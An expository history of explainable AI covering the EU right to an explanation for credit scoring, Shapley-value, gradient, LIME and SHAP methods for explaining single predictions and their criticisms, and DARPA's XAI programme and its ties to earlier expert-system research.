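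An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done its duty, and CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive, and the expert's list amounted to full transparency. It included the data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

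The CJEU instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. It found that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The CJEU reasoned, much as Bayamlıoğlu had, that people cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

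It also suggested that, in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Nora's American lender does not have to do this. A European one might tell her that a longer time at her address would have raised her score to 110 at most, still short of 120, and that she would need to reduce her debts as well. This would be more useful to her than two words in a letter, and a lender that used a neural network could also produce it, by running the network on altered versions of her application.

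Formulas can still be useful under the ruling. Nora's scorecard fits in a small table, and many people could follow it. The CJEU objected to handing over a complex formula with nothing else. But if a plain explanation replaces the expert's list, CK loses the formula and the other scores, which she could have used to detect a false account from the company. The Austrian court had worried that a company could give incorrect information if nobody could check it. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, but she could not easily test that explanation herself.

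Its answer on trade secrets partly fills the gap. A company that considers the information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This must be done case by case, which rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The person affected may therefore receive an explanation while an official gets access to the workings behind it. This division seems sensible, provided that the official has the time and expertise to compare the two.

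Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation if they are significantly affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system. They may ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Article 86 covers decisions that a loan officer makes after reading a score, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those made solely by automated means.

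## Explaining one prediction at a time: methods of 2006 to 2010

Rule extraction methods of the 1990s were designed to describe everything a network did, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. Between 2006 and 2010, several groups of researchers developed methods for explaining single predictions. These methods give each input a score, which is positive if the input's value raised the result and negative if it lowered it. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining machine learning models, produce the same kind of score.

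### Evidence that adds up

In 2006 Poulin and colleagues introduced ExplainD, a framework for displaying the evidence behind the decisions of additive classifiers. An additive classifier scores each input separately and adds the scores, as a lender's scorecard does. Poulin and colleagues thought users in some fields would not accept a classifier without an explanation of its reasoning. They applied ExplainD to three common types: linear support vector machines, logistic regression and naive Bayes.

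Naive Bayes multiplies, but logarithms make it additive. Suppose one in five plants in the garden centre's records died, so the starting odds of death are 1 to 4. Yellow leaves were twice as common among the plants that died as among the survivors, and wet soil was four times as common. For a plant with both, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 2 and by 4 to get 2 to 1, a 67 per cent chance of death. In base-2 logarithms, the starting odds contribute −2, the leaves +1 and the soil +2, for a total of +1. A program can then draw a bar for each fact.

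*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a similar example from the passenger list of the *Titanic*. A naive Bayes model raises its estimate of one passenger's chance of survival from 32 to 67 per cent. Only her being female counts in her favour, while travelling third class and being an adult both count against her.

The bars show exactly the numbers the classifier added, but their meaning depends on what the plant is compared with. In the garden centre's formula, 3 × wetness − 2 × light − 10, four hours of light contribute −8 compared with no light, so the light seems to have protected the plant. But if the average plant gets six hours, this one got two hours less than average, which raised its score by 4. Both figures are correct, but they would lead the owner to opposite conclusions about moving the pot.

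### Removing one input

A neural network has no separate numbers to display. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, of the University of Ljubljana, proposed a method that works for any classifier in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). It removes one input and measures how much the prediction changes:

contribution of input i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f(x) is the probability that the model predicts for case x. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the second term averages the predictions for every possible value of that input, weighted by how common each value is, and keeps the other inputs fixed. Suppose a network predicts a 0.8 chance of death for a plant in wet soil and 0.2 for the same plant in dry soil, and 30 per cent of plants have wet soil. The average prediction is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, so the wet soil contributed 0.8 − 0.38 = 0.42.

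The method can also compare the logarithms of the probabilities or of the odds. The choice of measure matters most near certainty. When a probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99, it changes by only 0.04, but the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

Like Debrief, the Ljubljana method could miss facts that were each enough to determine the prediction. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a missed payment or heavy debts, and an applicant has both. The model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. If the program removes the missed payment, the debts still guarantee a refusal, so the average prediction stays at 1 and the missed payment's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The debts' contribution is also 0, for the same reason.

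### Dividing the credit

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this case, in the form "1 OR 1", to show the flaw in removing one input at a time. They fixed this by considering every subset of the inputs. For a subset S, Δ(S) is the average prediction when only the values in S are known, minus the average prediction when no values are known. They treated all values of an input as equally likely. Three of the four combinations of x1 and x2 lead to a refusal, so the average prediction is 0.75 before anything is known about the applicant.

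| What is known | Average prediction | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 0.25 |
| Heavy debts | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.25 |

If the program is given the missed payment first, the prediction rises by 0.25, and the debts then add nothing. If it is given the debts first, they raise the prediction by 0.25 and the missed payment adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.125, and these shares add up to the whole rise from 0.75 to 1.

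With n inputs, the general formula for the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is how much i changes the average prediction once those inputs are known. For the missed payment, this gives ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0 = 0.125.

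This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. It is the only division that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two players who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares.
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

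The first three make sense for explanations. For instance, an input that never affects the model should score zero. The fourth is harder to justify, because a user who wants to know about one prediction has no second game to add to it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko singled out the first three as of particular interest.

### Sampling instead of counting

The number of subsets doubles with every extra input, and each Δ is itself an average over all the combinations of the unknown inputs. An earlier version of the method, from 2009, also had to retrain the classifier for each subset. The 2010 version avoids both problems by sampling. To score the missed payment in a model with three inputs, it works as follows:

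1. It puts the inputs in a random order, such as debts, missed payment, recent move.
2. It makes up a second applicant at random, say one with no debts, no missed payment and a recent move.
3. It builds two mixtures of the real applicant and the invented one. Both have the real applicant's debts, because debts come before the missed payment in the order, and the invented applicant's recent move, which comes after it. Only one has the real applicant's missed payment.
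4. It runs the model on both mixtures and records the difference.
5. It repeats this many times and averages the differences.

In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per input are enough to bring 99 per cent of the scores within 0.01 of their true values, however many inputs the model has. About a thousand per input often gave a reasonable approximation. On a laptop, most explanations took less than a minute, but one model with 279 inputs needed over an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko noted that an explanation with a hundred inputs would be hard to read anyway.

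Like TREPAN's invented applicants, the mixtures may describe people who could not exist, which can distort the scores.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured the method's speed and accuracy but relied on examples to show that it was useful. In one example, two models classed an animal as a bird. The scores showed that a decision tree had used only its feathers, while a more complex model had also counted its two legs and lack of teeth, among other features. In another, a model predicted that a patient's breast cancer would not return, mainly because few lymph nodes were affected. Oncologists found this type of explanation "very useful", but the paper gives no figures and does not report whether the explanations changed any decision.

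### Following the slope

David Baehrens and colleagues in Germany had a different approach. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explains a prediction by its gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each input. A slope measures how fast the predicted probability rises or falls as the input increases slightly:

explanation of case x₀ = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

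In the garden centre's formula, the slopes of the score are 3 for wetness and −2 for light for every plant. In a more complicated model, the slopes vary from case to case. For example, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate one species of iris from two others, one with smaller petals than the first species and one with larger petals. A single importance score for petal size would have hidden this difference.

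Their main test concerned 6,512 chemical compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. They trained a model on 2,000 of them, using counts of 142 molecular substructures, and calculated slopes for the other 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures were harmful. Nine of these generally had positive slopes, and the tenth was too rare in the training data. All five substructures known to counteract the harmful ones had negative slopes. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, usually make a compound more likely to cause mutations, but not if it is a steroid. The slopes reflected this exception, as almost all of those for steroids with epoxides were just below zero.

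This is stronger evidence than the oncologists' approval because chemists had established the facts independently. But the comparison tests the model and the explanation together. If the model had learned false chemistry, an accurate explanation would have contradicted the chemists' findings.

Slopes can also miss an important input. Suppose a plant dies in both dry and soaked soil and does best when the wetness is 5. The slope is zero at 5, although wetness decides whether the plant lives. Baehrens and colleagues suggested using second derivatives in such cases, which show that wetness matters but don't give a direction. Second derivatives don't help where the prediction is completely flat.

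For classifiers that output only a label, "How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" (2010) fitted a stand-in model and used its slopes as the explanation. On handwritten twos and eights, the stand-in gave a different label from the original on 2 per cent of the test images. That is high fidelity, but two models can give the same labels and still have different slopes.

A slope and a Shapley value measure different things. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that subtracts the square of an input, for a person whose value is 4. If values in the population are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the input's Shapley value is −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, it is +12, because 4 is now low by comparison. The slope is −8 in both cases, so lowering the value would raise the person's score. A rejected applicant who used the signs of Shapley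 values as advice could easily lower their score.

### What the scores leave out

The scores for the lender's model do not show that either problem alone would have been enough for a refusal. A second model could start at 0.5 and add 0.25 for each problem. It would also average 0.75 and output 1 for an applicant with both problems, so each problem would again score 0.125. But paying off the debts would lower the applicant's result to 0.75 in the second model and leave it at 1 in the lender's.

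The two models differ in how their inputs interact. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method calculates the interaction, which is −0.25 in the first model and zero in the second, but splits it equally between the two inputs. They left the display of important interactions to later work. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves more generally that, with three or more inputs, one can alter a function so that a different order of adding the inputs becomes the best one, without changing any Shapley value. It attributes this to the fourth of Shapley's conditions.

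Unlike MYCIN's HOW command, none of these methods describes the steps between the inputs and the result. Two networks that always give the same answers get the same Shapley values, even if they compute those answers differently.

The scores also don't show whether the pattern a model has learned is sensible. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, but only someone who knew how the hospital treated those patients could have seen the danger. Štrumbelj and Kononenko made the same point with a model trained on random data, where the scores correctly showed the patterns the model had learned, even though none of them were real.

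### From Ljubljana to LIME and SHAP

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered versions of a case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a short additive formula to the model's outputs, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

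Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the images had influenced the predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group, and being asked the same questions twice may have made some students suspicious. Still, the explanations almost certainly helped, because they highlighted the snow and the students knew that standing in snow does not make an animal a wolf.

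SHAP began with *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), in which Lundberg and Lee wrote that they were extending the method Štrumbelj had developed in Ljubljana. Their better-known paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explained a prediction with an additive formula. Among explanations of this form, only those using Shapley values had all three properties that Lundberg and Lee considered desirable. They also found a way to calculate these values with a regression like LIME's, giving the most weight to versions of the case that kept nearly all of its inputs or very few.

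The reference lists help to separate what the two tools' designers took from earlier work from what merely looks similar:

| Earlier work | In LIME's references? | In SHAP's references (2017)? |
|---|---|---|
| TREPAN (1996) | Yes | No |
| Herlocker and colleagues' MovieLens study (2000) | Yes | No |
| ExplainD (2006) | No | No |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) | No | No |
| Baehrens and colleagues | Yes | No |
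| Štrumbelj and Kononenko | Yes, the 2010 paper | Yes, a 2014 paper |

SHAP clearly builds on work from Ljubljana. The 2017 paper also credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an earlier result on linear models and thanks Štrumbelj for feedback. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits their 2010 paper with introducing Shapley values for single predictions. A 2001 paper in SHAP's references had already applied Shapley values to regression.

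LIME is less directly based on earlier methods. Ribeiro and colleagues cite TREPAN as an example of fitting a readable model to another model's predictions, and observe that gradients capture "a similar locality intuition" to their own, but they present both as related work rather than as the source of LIME. They also tested LIME against Baehrens and colleagues' stand-in method, on models simple enough for the important inputs to be known. LIME found more than 90 per cent of these inputs, far more than the older method. A third method, which removed one input at a time, did badly on decision trees because removing a single input often left the prediction unchanged, a weakness Štrumbelj and Kononenko had demonstrated with "1 OR 1".

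ExplainD resembles both tools, but neither paper cites it. It is indirectly linked to SHAP through Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper, which discusses both ExplainD and the 2008 method. The idea of removing inputs is older still. Baehrens and colleagues mention 1992 work in which Suermondt measured the effect of leaving out a single finding in a Bayesian network. By the late 2010s, LIME was also influencing this line of work, and *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, on software by Robnik-Šikonja, cites it.

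### A deciding input that scores zero

Shapley values have since attracted a good deal of criticism. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two inputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.25, although one would expect x1 to get all the credit, because x1 is 1 and that makes the output 1 whatever x2 is. The average output is 0.75. Learning x1 first raises the expected output to 1, a change of +0.25. Learning x2 first raises it to 1.25, and learning x1 next lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The score for x1 is the average of its two changes, which is 0. The score for x2 is the average of +0.5, its change when learned first, and 0, its change when learned second.

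*The Explanation Game* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, partly defends Shapley values. It places the fault in what SHAP divides up, the change in the average prediction, rather than in Shapley's way of dividing it. The group proposes dividing a quantity based on which inputs are enough to guarantee the output. For example, if a set of inputs had a value of 1 when it guaranteed the output and 0 otherwise, x1 would get the full score and x2 would get nothing.

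The original scores are also defensible. Someone who learned only that x2 was 1 should expect a higher output than before, and the 0.25 reflects this. The scores correctly describe how expectations change, but most people who read them probably want to know what decided the result, and the usual name, "feature importance", encourages them to read the scores that way.

The scores also depend on how the program fills in the unknown inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that an input the model ignores is guaranteed a score of zero only if the program fills in the other inputs without regard to it. Suppose a lender's model uses income but not postcode. If the program fills in a missing income with one typical of the applicant's postcode, the postcode gets a nonzero score. An American lender that gave postcode as a reason in a refusal letter because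 of that score would break the CFPB's rule on accurate reasons.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reached a broader conclusion about methods, such as SHAP, whose scores are linear and add up to the prediction. For reasonably flexible models, these methods can fail to do better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves. The paper recommended deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

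Lundberg and Lee had supported SHAP with small studies in which people divided the credit for a result among its causes. SHAP matched their answers better than LIME did, which suggests that people find its division fair, but not that it helps them make decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Shapley values improve decisions. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with either one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. None of the versions made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The usual automatic measures of an explanation's quality also poorly predicted whether people found it clear.

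The wolf experiment had a better result, perhaps because its students were judging a classifier, and one odd explanation was enough to make them doubt it. The participants in the fraud study had to decide whether a particular case was risky, and a list of what had influenced the model gave them no new evidence about the case.

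## DARPA's programme of 2016 to 2021 and what it took from earlier work

In August 2016, DARPA briefed potential bidders on a research programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. LIME had just appeared, and the programme's managers used it as an example of how to explain a black box. Over the next five years they funded a dozen teams, tested explanations on thousands of people and made the abbreviation XAI familiar. Several writers have suggested that researchers in the new field forgot the earlier work. The programme's documents give mixed evidence, since one contains a long history of expert systems and another cites nothing published before 2015.

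### Three ways to explain a network

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked for techniques to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning (2016) gave bidders a three-part scope: explainable models, the interface that presents the explanations, and the psychology of explanation.

David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha, who led its evaluation, described two kinds of user they wanted to help in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from a program that searches huge amounts of video and text, and has to decide which ones to report. An operator sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and has to decide what to trust it with next time. Both need more than a reason for one result, so DARPA defined explainable AI as systems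 that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. RIETO would not have met the last requirement, because it justified lathe plans without using the planner's trace.

Gunning and Aha wrote that they preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because they wanted to help people through effective explanations and were interested in the psychology of explaining. They did not mention van Lent's 2004 paper, so DARPA may have borrowed the name or arrived at it independently.

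The programme had three technical strategies. Suppose the garden centre now has a deep network that looks at a photograph of a plant and labels it "overwatered":

- Deep explanation changes the network or adds to it. Engineers might train it so that some of its internal units respond to things people have words for, such as yellow leaves. They might also train a second network to write a caption giving reasons for the label.
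- Interpretable models are more structured from the start. The centre might use a short list of rules learned from its records.
- Model induction leaves the network as it is and experiments on it. An engineer alters the photograph, records how the label changes and fits a simpler model to the results, as LIME does.

These strategies differ greatly in fidelity. The learned rules are the model, so an explanation that cites them matches the computation. A caption from a second network is a reconstructive explanation like REX's, and it could mention yellow leaves when the first network had relied on the colour of the pot.

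Gunning and Aha drew a chart that placed deep learning highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite corner. The chart, which they called "notional", contained no measurements. It still shaped the programme, which aimed to give engineers more choices between the two extremes.

### Eleven teams and 12,700 participants

Work began in May 2017. Of the eleven teams that built systems, five worked on analysing data, three on autonomous systems and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

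Each team picked a task and compared four conditions: people used the explainable system with its explanations, the same system with only some of them, the same system with none, or a good conventional system that could not produce explanations. Switching the explanations off isolates their effect. The comparison with a conventional system is also necessary, because a network rebuilt to be explainable might be less accurate and leave its users worse off even with excellent explanations.

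The evaluators measured the explanations in five ways: quality against set criteria, user satisfaction, how well users could predict what the system would do, how well they performed the task, and whether they knew when not to rely on the system. This was a clear advance on most earlier tests. An explanation that made every film attractive would have scored highest in the MovieLens experiment but poorly on DARPA's measure of trust, which counted misplaced confidence as a failure.

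Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing from July 2021, put the total number of participants at 12,700. About 10,800 of them worked through a study alone, many of them probably online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. The main findings were:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter.
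- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them could make people's performance worse.

Physicians had already expressed a preference for explanations in 1980, as had MovieLens users in 2000. The result on hard tasks is more informative, and the maze experiments of 2023 were consistent with it. But the briefing gives no effect sizes, and its only reference for these findings is a May 2019 report on the first phase. The 12,700 participants were also spread over many tasks and systems, so no single finding rests on all of them.

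Some teams found other uses for explanations. A Berkeley team's method, Guided Zoom, checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence it used in training, and corrects some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft. Guided Zoom makes this check automatically, whereas Swartout had found an error in the digitalis adviser by working out reasons for its steps.

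Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a classifier for collapsed lungs by showing radiologists selected examples from its training data. The radiologists could then predict the classifier's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that they understood the classifier, including its errors, but it does not show that the examples improved diagnosis.

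The Berkeley team also let people give a self-driving system advice in words, and found that this raised trust much more than explanations alone did. Users of the art recommender CHIP had also wanted to steer the system, and had given it false ratings to do so.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, reported more discouraging results. They found that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often kept them despite the explanations. They also reported that many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and could not be explained usefully. Gunning and Aha had criticised the early symbolic systems for being too brittle, and these newer agents had the same problem.

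### The history that DARPA paid for

The IHMC team reviewed the literature for the programme, and Clancey was one of the authors. A first version appeared in February 2018, and the 2019 edition added nearly 200 references. Mueller and colleagues divided explanation systems into three generations:

| Generation | Period | Typical explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late 1970s to mid-1980s | The program's rules and goals, put into English | Often true, but not what the user wanted to know |
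| Second | From the mid-1980s | Justifications and dialogue, adapted to the user | Few systems left the laboratory, apart from some tutors |
| Third | From the mid-2010s | Pictures, scores and text about learned models | Much of it suited other researchers better than users |

The boundaries between generations are loose, and Mueller and colleagues use XPLAIN to illustrate the first generation but then credit it with an advance that belongs to the second. Still, the scheme shows, as a list of systems would not, that most third-generation work tried to reveal a program's inner workings, as first-generation work had. The task had become harder. MYCIN's rules began as an expert's statements, so they were fairly easy to turn back into English, but nobody had ever said what a network's weights meant. Mueller and colleagues expected the new systems to struggle even to match explanations that researchers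 had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

They also warned against blaming the failure of medical expert systems on poor explanations, as writers often do. Between 1975 and 1980, MYCIN had more basic problems that better explanations would not have fixed. Hospitals had no patient databases for it to use and no terminals on the wards, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

The review's most striking success was SHERLOCK, a tutor that taught people to find faults in electronic circuits. Apprentices with three years' experience trained on it for about 25 hours and then outperformed technicians with ten or more years' experience. The training included realistic practice as well as explanation, so the gains cannot all be credited to the explanations. Hoffman and Clancey, in *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless argued that XAI researchers had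 much to learn from such tutors, whose designers faced many of the same problems in helping people understand.

In a short paragraph on the early systems, Gunning and Aha observed that "simply summarizing the inner workings of a system" does not explain it sufficiently. The paragraph has no references, so readers could not tell where the point came from. Mueller and colleagues had written in DARPA's own review that it was "not enough to simply summarize the inner working of the system". The wording is so close that the lesson, which Swartout and Johanna Moore had drawn from expert systems in 1988, probably reached DARPA's managers through that review.

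The review predicted that the third generation would have to relearn many of the old lessons. A later study by Robert Hoffman, another of its authors, suggests that it did. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Hoffman examined 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021 and sorted their explanations into seven categories, from surface features to interactive adaptation. Interactive explanations helped people most in making sense of a system but were used least, even though second-generation researchers had been arguing for dialogue since the 1980s.

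### Counting citations

The best-known evidence that XAI researchers neglected earlier work concerns social science. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) examined the 23 papers on the reading list for an XAI workshop. They set aside one survey of psychology and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. In their text, they report that four of the 17 cited relevant research on how people explain things, and that one of those four built on it. In their table, they count four that cited it and a fifth that built on it. Only four of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate used data from human behaviour.

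Miller and colleagues called this a light survey and did not claim it was comprehensive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) simplified the result, reporting that none of the papers used social science. The count did not cover older AI research, so it cannot show that anyone had forgotten MYCIN. Miller and colleagues cited the MYCIN book on their first page.

Miller and colleagues wanted researchers to borrow several findings. Why-questions usually imply a contrast, as van Fraassen had argued, and people expect one or two causes, not all of them. People also judge explanations more by usefulness and relevance than by how likely the stated cause is to be true, and they have too strong a preference for simple ones. Miller and colleagues suggested that simpler explanations might help to establish trust. Relying on them for that could repeat the mistake of the MovieLens bar chart, which was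 simple, popular and misleading. Knowing what people like in an explanation can help designers inform users, but designers can also use that knowledge just to please them.

The advice reached the field. By the end of 2022, Tim Miller's longer review of the same research had 1,044 citations, 408 of them from that year, according to *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024). In Jacovi's count of the philosophy papers cited by computer scientists in XAI, *Contrastive Explanation* came first, with 6.4 per cent of the citations. Hempel and Oppenheim's paper on explanation as logical deduction, which Miller and colleagues had advised researchers to leave behind, was among the next few, with 3.5 per cent.

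The best evidence on links to older AI research is a map of 289 core papers and the 12,412 papers that cited them, in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018). The map places two core papers close together if many later papers cited both. Work on expert systems, Bayesian networks and case-based reasoning was close to later work on recommender systems and on devices that respond to their surroundings. The recent papers on interpretable machine learning were "not well connected" to any of it. Even the classifier explanations of the mid-2000s were closer to expert systems than to these recent papers. Research on rule extraction was still active but isolated.

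Abdul and colleagues offered three possible reasons: the old methods might be obsolete, the new papers might address different problems, or their authors might have neglected earlier work. The map can't show which is right because it records only which papers people cited together. The researchers had also chosen more than a quarter of their initial collection by hand. The map is still good evidence of separate communities, and it shows that not everyone had forgotten expert systems, because researchers who studied users had kept citing them.

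Jacovi's figures for computer science support the same conclusion. XAI computer scientists cited the LIME and SHAP papers most, and none of their ten most cited papers is about expert systems. However, those ten account for only about 6.5 per cent of the citations, so older work could easily appear in the rest. Jacovi also relied on modern keywords, which favours authors who use them.

Some authors complained at the time that earlier work was being neglected. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) observes that explainability "seems to be rediscovered today" although researchers had studied it since the beginning of AI. In a talk, Clancey (2019) called Apple's and Netflix's programs "primitive" beside the best expert systems of the 1970s, and recalled using MYCIN's explanations every day to refine its medical rules. The comparison is fair for explanations,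 but MYCIN did not have to choose among thousands of films for millions of people.

More recent papers do cite the early work. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) lists Clancey's study of MYCIN's rules and Wick and Thompson's paper on REX among its references, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists the MYCIN book and TREPAN.

### Borrowed or reinvented?

Several ideas in the programme resemble earlier ones, but a resemblance alone does not show that anyone borrowed them.

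| In DARPA's programme | Earlier work | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| IHMC's research on explanation | MYCIN, NEOMYCIN and tutoring systems | Strong: Clancey worked on all of them |
| Model induction | TREPAN | Indirect: Gunning and Aha cited LIME, whose paper cites TREPAN |
| Raytheon BBN's use of past cases to support an answer | Case-based reasoning | Weak: Aha worked in that field, but the overview cites none of it |
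| Texas A&M's simple models that mimic a deep network | Rule extraction | None in the overview |
| Charles River's removal of one concept at a time | Debrief | None in the overview |
| After-action reviews for operators | Full Spectrum Command | None in the overview |

The programme's clearest link to earlier work was through people. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey describes his work for the programme, some 40 years after he joined the MYCIN team. The absence of a citation to older work is weaker evidence that a team didn't draw on it, because Gunning and Aha had only a few paragraphs for each team, and a team might have cited older work in its own papers.

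Some of the programme's ideas more likely came from sources other than the early explanation systems. Charles River's method includes or removes a concept, such as a recognisable part of an image, and measures the effect on the network. Debrief tested a simulated pilot's decision in a similar way, but Chari and colleagues relate Charles River's method to Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. After-action reviews were an established Army practice, so DARPA could have thought of using them without the example of a computer game. Independent rediscovery seems the best explanation in both cases. It also suggests that the ideas were sound, since people with different starting points arrived at them.

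### Lipton's two meanings and Rudin's objection

In 2016, while DARPA was recruiting its teams, Lipton argued that researchers used "interpretable" for several unrelated things. He sorted them into transparency and post hoc explanation. He described three levels of transparency: simulatability (of the whole model), decomposability (into parts with a plain meaning) and algorithmic transparency (of the training procedure). Post hoc explanations include text, pictures, accounts of a single prediction and examples of similar cases.

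A model can be transparent at one of the three levels but not at another. If the garden centre replaced "wetness" with a complicated combination of ten sensor readings, the owner could still do the sum, but the number 3 in front of it would no longer mean anything to her. Lipton used this kind of case to argue that a linear formula is not automatically more interpretable than a deep network.

DARPA's strategies only partly match Lipton's division. Interpretable models aim at transparency and model induction produces post hoc explanations, but deep explanation covers both. Having a network's units stand for features such as yellow leaves or wet soil makes it more decomposable, while adding a second network to generate captions for it leaves the original network unchanged.

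Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that researchers should stop producing post hoc explanations for important decisions. She reasoned that a stand-in model used to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched in every case, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, people cannot safely rely on it, because they do not know whether their own case is among the other 10 per cent.

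Rudin argued that people accept black-box models because they believe readable models are less accurate. She reproduced DARPA's chart as an example of this belief and pointed out that the chart was not based on data. Her main counterexample was a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts that can use more than a hundred pieces of information. Defendants could check whether the court had their age right and object to a rule that treats men and women differently. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for such decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

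The objection to stand-in models is convincing, but it does not apply to every post hoc explanation. "With seven hours of light, the label would have been 'safe'" is an incomplete but true statement about the garden centre's classifier, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier again. The argument about accuracy also depends on the task. Rudin's best examples were tables of facts about people, where each column already has a meaning. Many of DARPA's teams worked with images and video, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would not help anyone.

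Earlier that year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London had argued that careful tests of a system's accuracy would serve patients better than a demand for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. Such tests work well when their conditions resemble those in which doctors will use the system. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed a test on past records, and only people who could see what it had learned could stop it from being used.

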